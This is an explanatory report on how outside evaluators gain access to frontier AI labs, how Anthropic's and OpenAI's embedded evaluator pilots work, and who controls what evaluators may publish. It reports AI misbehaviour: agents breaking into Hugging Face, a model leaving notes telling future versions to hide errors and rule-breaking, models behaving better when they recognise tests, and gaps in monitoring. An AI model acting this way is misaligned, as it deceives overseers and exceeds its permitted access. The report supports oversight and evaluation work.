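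Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes calls for an exemption as a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

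Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the authorities to issue guidance. Their opposition is notable because they were a business lobby's own experts, although the panel was informal and its members anonymous. One specialist preferred guidance partly because the authorities can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a law. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

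A company that wants antitrust guidance can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The head of the department's antitrust division has invited AI developers to bring their concerns to him. A letter would not stop private parties or state governments from suing, although a court might find it persuasive. It is probably enough protection for exchanging jailbreaks and incident reports. An agreement to delay new models would need much stronger protection, which officials have shown little interest in providing.

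### The case for an intermediary

Ball argues that developers need a third party, either a government or a private body, because sharing directly could breach competition law. The officials' statements suggest that he overstates the legal risk of sharing technical warnings. But an intermediary can make a lawful exchange easier to defend, because it can remove commercial details before any competitor sees them. It can't make an unlawful agreement lawful, so developers who used it to agree on when to release their models would still be coordinating.

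MITRE can compare one airline with the rest of the industry because it holds data that airlines would not give to a competitor. An AI intermediary could do the same with results from a common set of tests, telling a developer privately if its model failed more often than the others. It could also check whether the models were similar enough for their results to be pooled. Companies already share confidential material with outsiders when they have a reason to. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditors, potential buyers and firms that test computer security.

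No existing body fits the role perfectly. The Frontier Model Forum has a working system, but its members are the companies whose data it would judge. CAISI has technical staff, but companies may worry about reporting their failures to it because the administration has already blocked models from release. A nonprofit that the developers didn't control and that couldn't punish them would be closer to the aviation model. It would need strong security to protect its records of unpatched weaknesses.

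### How far the comparisons hold

Nuclear operators had unusual reasons to cooperate. When they founded INPO, most sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices and rarely competed for customers. They also shared the cost of accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other", since another accident like Three Mile Island could have ended the industry.

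AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company that delays a model to fix a flaw may lose business to one that doesn't. No law makes one developer pay for another's accident. Developers do share some of the political harm from an accident. OpenAI's incident in July, for example, was among the reasons Amodei gave for slowing the whole industry. But that harm is uncertain, and a company may also hope to gain from a rival's embarrassment.

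Companies that compete for customers can still share safety information. Airlines do so while competing on many routes, and nuclear operators kept their industry safety organization, INPO, after some states opened their electricity markets to competition. Much depends on whether the information helps a rival commercially. An airline gains little from learning that another's pilots often approach a runway too fast, but an AI developer could gain a good deal from learning how a competitor trains its models to behave reliably.

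AI developers can share warnings about jailbreaks and attackers most easily, because they all face similar attacks and a warning reveals little about how a model works. INPO-style peer review would be much harder, because engineers from one developer would have to watch another prepare an unreleased model. Independent reviewers could take their place, but they would still need someone able to act on their warnings. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO had identified the problem years before a regulator forced the owner to fix it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

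## Giving outside evaluators access to confidential models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting independent evaluators work inside their offices. What those evaluators can conclude depends on how much the companies show them. The companies have good reasons to be cautious, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and an evaluator who works for several developers could reveal one company's methods to another.

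### What each depth of access allows

An evaluator with black-box access needs only one successful answer to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but proving that it can't is much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and that results on those are a poor guide to the rest. Black-box access also prevents testers from studying the parts of a system separately. A commercial product usually combines a model with filters that screen requests and answers, and testers can't tell from the outside which part caused a refusal. If the refusals come only from the filters, anyone who steals the model gets a version that doesn't refuse.

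Grey-box access often includes the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Customers usually see at most a summary of it. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator who reads this text may find that the model planned to deceive the user, even if its answer looks harmless. Finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its answer.

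With white-box access, testers can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. They can also train the model to stop refusing. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably had it already and the safeguards were hiding it. If determined testers still can't bring the skill out, they have much better grounds for thinking that the model lacks it, although a more skilled team might succeed. Researchers can also study the model's internal activity, but they can't yet read it reliably enough to certify that a model has no harmful intentions.

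Reviewers can use documents and interviews to check whether a company's safety argument follows from what the company knows, which they could not do by prompting the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers still depend on the company to hand over unfavourable documents as well as favourable ones.

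Casper and colleagues conclude that evaluators should always disclose what access they had. Without that disclosure, someone who reads that testers "found no dangerous capability" can't tell whether they spent two days prompting the model or two months working with its weights.

### Risks that tests of the finished model miss

Outside testers have traditionally received the final checkpoint, or one close to it, shortly before release, though OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Even an early checkpoint shows a model at only one point in its development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise long before release.

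Developers use new models internally, often giving them access to company code and computers. A model with harmful goals could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it, because testing a model just before release can't prevent harm the model does months earlier.

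Training can also produce behaviour that a finished model rarely shows. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. An evaluator with training records could look for when this began and what the training was rewarding at the time. An evaluator with only the final model would have to provoke the behaviour without knowing that it had ever occurred.

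Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures. For example, a developer may have a good monitoring system that covers only some of the places where its agents run, and no test of the model would reveal that gap.

Any test of behaviour may also understate misbehaviour, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate *p* in the others and in real use. The measured rate of misbehaviour will then be (1 − *r*) × *p*. If the true rate is 5% and the model recognises 80% of the tests, the evaluator will measure 1%.

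Recognition also weakens a clean record. Only the tests that the model fails to recognise count, so the usual upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* clean tests becomes

3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

When *r* is 80%, 1,000 clean tests count as only 200, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If the model recognises every test, a clean record gives no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Evaluators seldom know *r*. The chain of thought helps, because models sometimes write that a task looks like a test, but a model might suspect this without writing it. With white-box access, researchers can try to find and suppress the internal signals linked to that suspicion. Records of real work inside the company avoid much of the problem, since nobody designed that work as a test. This is one of the strongest arguments for giving outsiders access to a developer's logs as well as its models.

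### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with auditors taking less on trust and examining more of the company at each higher level.

| Level | What it requires | What it can establish | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | How the audited system performs, provided that the company's information is accurate and complete | Yes, as the best of existing practice |
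| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to risks across the company | Whether the company's wider practices support its claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A review of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Stronger conclusions about the whole company, but not that major deception is impossible | No |
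| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | No |

The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusions, not the developer's safety. A company could pass an AAL-1 audit and still be dangerous, and an AAL-2 audit could find serious failings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers start with AAL-1 and that those closest to the state of the art reach AAL-2 soon.

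Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can't rule out that a developer is deliberately misleading its auditors. It might, for example, show them a safer version of its model or hide a training run. To rule this out, auditors would need to confirm which models were running on the company's computers, but they don't yet have practical tools for doing so across a large developer. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research on such tools, and the leading developers to take part in early trials of AAL-3.

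They also argue that an audit's conclusions should expire when their assumptions stop being true. A new safeguard or a change to the model could invalidate an audit within days. They suggest checking fast-changing parts of a system automatically, reviewing major changes as they happen, and examining slower-changing areas such as governance less often.

### On-site work

A company can protect confidential material by letting outsiders see it only on company premises. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

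These measures make it hard to copy files, but evaluators can still remember what they read. In October, developers and evaluators were discussing further precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a rival at the same time. Constant observation can weaken the evaluation, because employees may be less frank and the company learns what the evaluators suspect while they are still investigating.

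Companies can also show their most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. An AI model could read material too sensitive even for that and summarize it for the auditors. The auditors would then have to trust that model, which is awkward if it comes from the company they are auditing.

On-site work is the most developed method and the only one that suits open-ended investigation. It protects the company well if the evaluators keep their promises. But the evaluators can't independently verify that they have seen everything, because the company runs the network they are inspecting.

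### Secure computing environments

Sometimes neither side wants to show its material to the other. A government institute may have secret test questions about weapons, while the developer has secret weights. A *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, could let them run the test anyway:

1. The two sides inspect and approve the program that will run the test.
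2. The program is loaded into the enclave, and the chip issues a signed statement identifying exactly which program it is.
3. Each side checks the statement, then sends in its own material in encrypted form.
4. The program puts the questions to the model inside the enclave and releases only the agreed results.

Both sides must trust the program they approved, the chip's manufacturer, whose keys sign the statement, and the hardware's physical protection. In 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment attached to the computer's memory. If the test runs in the developer's data centre, the developer has the physical access that such an attack requires. A neutral data centre would reduce this risk but would require moving the weights out of the developer's buildings.

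The signed statement identifies the program, and it can also identify the model if the program calculates a digital fingerprint of the weights. The institute would still need a way to confirm that customers later got the model with that fingerprint.

Cloud companies already sell secure computing of this kind, but it is less proven for frontier models, which run on many chips at once. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for studying data without its owner handing it over, has piloted the approach with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a small public model in place of a confidential one.

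### Remote queries and CAISI's work with OpenMined

OpenMined's software also lets evaluators query data remotely and receive only the results. The AI company first publishes artificial data with the same layout as the real records. The evaluator writes a program and tests it on the artificial data. The company then reviews the program, runs it on the real records and returns the result. An evaluator could use this to count how often a monitoring system flagged an AI agent without reading the underlying conversations.

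Outside researchers have used the system to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, so it has worked at real companies, though on a different kind of question. It suits statistical analysis better than open-ended investigation, because an investigator who finds something odd usually wants to read the surrounding records, and the company must approve each new remote query.

The evaluator has to trust that the company ran the program unchanged on complete and genuine records, and the company has to worry about what the answers reveal when combined. For example, someone who asks for an average over 100 records and then over 99 of them can work out the missing one. Adding a little random noise to each answer prevents this but makes the answers less accurate.

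CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined to develop secure ways of evaluating AI. The partnership suits CAISI, which needs to protect its own test questions as well as developers' models. Better software could make developers more willing to cooperate and let CAISI keep its questions secret from them. But it would not oblige developers to connect their models, and the value of a remote test's results would still depend on the quality of the test.

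### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer would first publish a fingerprint of its model's weights. It would then supply a proof with each test answer that the model with that fingerprint had generated it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, so the developer could not secretly substitute a safer model for the test. If the developer attached the same kind of proof to the answers it gave customers, they could confirm that they were using the model evaluators had examined.

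This method requires the least trust in people because its guarantee depends on mathematics and the software that implements it, but it is also the furthest from practical use. In 2024, researchers reported generating a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and even at 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 answers would take 250 hours. An agent may need hundreds of runs to complete one task.

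The proof also covers only the calculation. It can't show that the questions were well chosen or that the company wasn't running a more dangerous model elsewhere. For now, an evaluator who wants to know how a developer trains, uses and monitors its models has to inspect those practices directly.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into his company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

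Anthropic announced its first detailed arrangements on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

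METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps the team's work separate, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see it.

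The other partnerships are less advanced. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may give SecureBio more access afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Its planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

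NDTV and Clubic both report that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead lists these as things Anthropic may remove from METR's reports, which would mean METR could see them but not publish them. The first version is more likely, because Clubic also gives Anthropic's reason for withholding the architecture, which is that evaluators may work for other companies too and the details could leak.

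The exclusions matter more for some questions than others. METR probably doesn't need to know a model's architecture to judge whether Anthropic investigates incidents properly. But a change in architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, which would affect whether monitoring its chain of thought still works. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Without customer data, METR is poorly placed to study how people misuse Claude in practice.

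### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, code, reasoning records, monitoring systems and approved staff |
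| Goodfire | What models' internal activity reveals during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks in training and testing, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |

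METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover how OpenAI monitors its agents.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but has agreed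 not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

The claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" covers all internal use. If Apollo sees only certain models over certain weeks, finding one attempt would disprove the claim, but finding none would support it only for those models and weeks.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and its team works on OpenAI's premises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety at OpenAI.

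Goodfire's role is closer to that of a specialist contractor. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The work could make models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

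Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* sets out the main complaints about the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that it was very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

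The restriction on staff contact is probably the most damaging. Evaluators searching through records need to know what to look for, and employees can often tell them which incident worried staff or which safeguard staff routinely bypass. Employees with serious concerns are also the least likely to want the company told before they speak to an evaluator.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak may bear a grudge, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being compelled, but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked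 the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and could get formal statements from the company about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the resources available include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation.

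That is far more than outside testers usually got a year earlier, and OpenAI's four assessors bring a wider range of methods than METR alone brings to Anthropic. But the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between the programme and the pledge. An employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague about work, and Anthropic had already given an outside team something close to that freedom a month earlier. Transluce accepts that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The two organisations running the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI, intend to follow it with broader access in early 2027. Whether they do will be a fair test of OpenAI's claim that this is only a first step.

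Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge but has not fully met it. It withholds some information even from METR, which has more access than any other evaluator. METR's arrangement resembles what Brundage and colleagues call an AAL-2 audit, because the team can look across the company and relies less on prepared statements. OpenAI's pilots have some of the depth of an AAL-2 audit but not its breadth.

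Doubts about OpenAI's pilots continued on 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to tell whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The article's summary attributes that judgement to researchers at Nightingale, but its opening paragraph seems to attribute it to Apollo, so it is unclear whether Apollo itself has complained. The concern is reasonable either way, given the terms Apollo accepted.

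### What six people can examine

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it accepts that the parallel is imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

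Apollo's six people at OpenAI, working for four months, provide 24 person-months. That is within the range that Stein and colleagues' experts gave for one kind of in-depth testing of a single model, but below their lowest estimate for a full set of such tests, 40 person-months. Apollo's team is therefore large enough for the one subject it has taken on. METR's six people at Anthropic would provide 72 person-months in a year, but they have a much wider remit, and Anthropic releases several models a year.

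A small team can still find serious problems. The two researchers from METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in about three weeks. But a small team can't show that the areas it didn't examine are safe.

Sampling can partly make up for a lack of staff. If six people read 300 randomly chosen records of agents at work and find no misconduct, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the records contain misconduct they would have recognised. That holds whether the company has ten thousand records or ten million, but only if the evaluators draw the sample themselves from a complete list, rather than reading records the company selected.

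Random sampling is a poor way to find a single catastrophic event, because an attack like the one on Hugging Face might appear in only a few records among millions. To find it, evaluators need automated searches, the monitoring system's alerts and employees who can tell them where to look. A team of six with unrestricted access to all of these could probably learn more than a much larger team that had to ask for each one.

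## Who controls what evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a developer sign confidentiality agreements, which limit how much of their findings they can share. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Most agreements the two companies have made since then let evaluators decide their own conclusions but let the company remove some of the evidence.

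### Why the evidence is hard to publish

The evidence that would convince an outsider is often information that a competitor or an attacker would want. An evaluator who thinks a change in training made a model deceptive can best prove it by describing the change. A precise description of a flaw in a monitoring system shows how to evade it. A person who had dealt with the developers told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk leads to arguments and redactions.

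Evaluators can also lose secrets unintentionally. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target.

A company can use the same contract terms to hide bad news, because an embarrassing fact about an unreleased model is usually "non-public information" too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name. She accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers shouldn't also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

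She gives three reasons. Other developers can copy a safety practice only if they know its details. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, can't contribute to safety standards without the facts. And if evaluators publish only their conclusions, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Her first reason also explains some of the companies' caution, since the details that let a rival copy a safety practice may also reveal how the model was trained. Her argument is therefore easier to apply to monitoring and incident reports than to methods that make models more capable.

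### What readers can infer under different controls

A company whose approval is required for publication can block a report. The published reports may be accurate, but they aren't a fair sample of all the studies. Suppose evaluators complete 20 studies and find serious problems in six. If the company approves all 14 favourable reports and two of the critical ones, the public sees problems in 2 of 16 studies, or 12.5%, although evaluators found them in 30% of the 20 they completed. Announcing each study before it begins would help readers notice missing reports.

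Redaction can do less damage, depending on what the company removes. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of an "assurance checklist". Lucas Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that none of the redactions affected its conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether the missing passages mattered, but those who trust METR can now rely on the report almost as if it were complete.

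Sometimes the company decides what is confidential before the evaluator writes the public report. For the 2026 study of four developers' internal models, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Omissions are not visible in a report written this way, so readers depend on the evaluator to mention any that matter.

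A delayed report can be correct but out of date, because the company may have changed the model or safeguard since the test. METR and Redwood's stress test of OpenAI's monitoring ended on 11 August 2026, and METR published its account about ten weeks later, on 22 October. The reason for the gap isn't clear from the dates. Evaluators need time to write, and a company may need time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. A fixed deadline for the company's review would make it easier to tell whether a delay was necessary or just suited the company.

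Some contracts also restrict what evaluators may report from conversations with staff. These restrictions matter most for facts that nobody wrote down, such as engineers' habit of switching off a slow safeguard. If the evaluator can say only that the company wouldn't confirm a statement, readers learn that a question is unresolved but don't learn the answer.

Keeping the contract secret makes it harder to judge what evaluators are free to publish. Reuters saw contract language that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A reader who doesn't know about such a clause may take silence on a subject to mean that the evaluators found nothing. Transluce published its main terms before starting work at OpenAI. Its final report will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

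Evaluators may also soften a report when no contract clause requires it. After OpenAI commented on METR and Redwood's report about the Hugging Face attack, the two nonprofits changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. A contractual right to publish doesn't remove that pressure as long as evaluators need developers to invite them back.

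### The October negotiations

Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions. The claim that both companies wanted strict control therefore depends on unnamed sources, although Anthropic confirmed it for new evaluators.

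The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. METR added a proposal on 14 October. According to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

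METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* applies the proposal to three questions: whether training may hide evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether a developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

### The terms the companies agreed

Anthropic announced its three tiers of evaluators the next day. OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms that Apollo announced, and Transluce published its own summary.

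| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | Anthropic must approve | Potentially the whole report | No right announced |
| Anthropic, second tier | The evaluator | Redacted material | Can dispute redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | METR | Narrowly defined categories | Can dispute redactions publicly without revealing the content |
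| OpenAI and Apollo | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, and some statements by staff | Can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Anthropic justifies requiring its approval in the first tier by saying that new evaluators are still learning how its models work. That is a good reason for Anthropic to check drafts for errors, but a right to comment would be enough for that. Readers of a favourable first-tier report should bear in mind that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

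Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information from METR's reports, such as customer data. OpenAI's terms allow it to request the removal of any confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. That exception may be hard to enforce, because a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. The restriction could hide some of the most important findings, since agents can cause harm inside a company long before release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings.

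Apollo's rule on conversations with staff works as follows:

1. An employee tells Apollo something relevant.
2. Apollo looks for independent evidence or asks OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that confirms it.
3. If either succeeds, Apollo may publish the information, subject to redaction.
4. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

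The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong or repeat rumours, and an attestation puts the company on record. But by requesting one, Apollo reveals to OpenAI what somebody said. If only three people knew about a problem, OpenAI could probably work out who had spoken. Apollo can reduce this risk by searching the records first, if it has access to the right ones. A refusal is also hard for readers to interpret, because a company might decline to confirm a false statement or an embarrassing true one.

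### A redacted finding written two ways

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic shows how much a right to explain redactions matters. METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, under an arrangement separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of this increase in pace to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

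Without a right to mention redactions, a summary of the finding might read like this invented example:

Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

A reader would naturally assume that the benchmark scores were the main evidence for both claims. With the right to explain, the evaluator could add:

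> Anthropic removed most of the evidence we found most informative. The benchmark scores support the estimate of speed but don't show its cause. For the 80% figure, readers must rely largely on our judgement of data they can't see. We and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret those data.

The second version reveals no secrets, but it changes how much confidence a reader should have in each claim. Outsiders can compare the benchmark estimate of 1.9 with the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Outsiders can't check the cause in a similar way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't properly test METR's tentative view that none is likely to stop progress in the next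 12 months.

METR did have the right to explain, and used it to tell readers that they had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. A German translation of its summary, republished in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drove the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was warning about. The second reason is serious, because the public also has an interest in keeping such methods from spreading. But it coincides with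 Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which reason justified which redaction.

An evaluator who sees both the public and private versions of a document can also say whether the public one overstates or understates the facts. On the same day, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so this is fairly good evidence that METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion at an awkward time.

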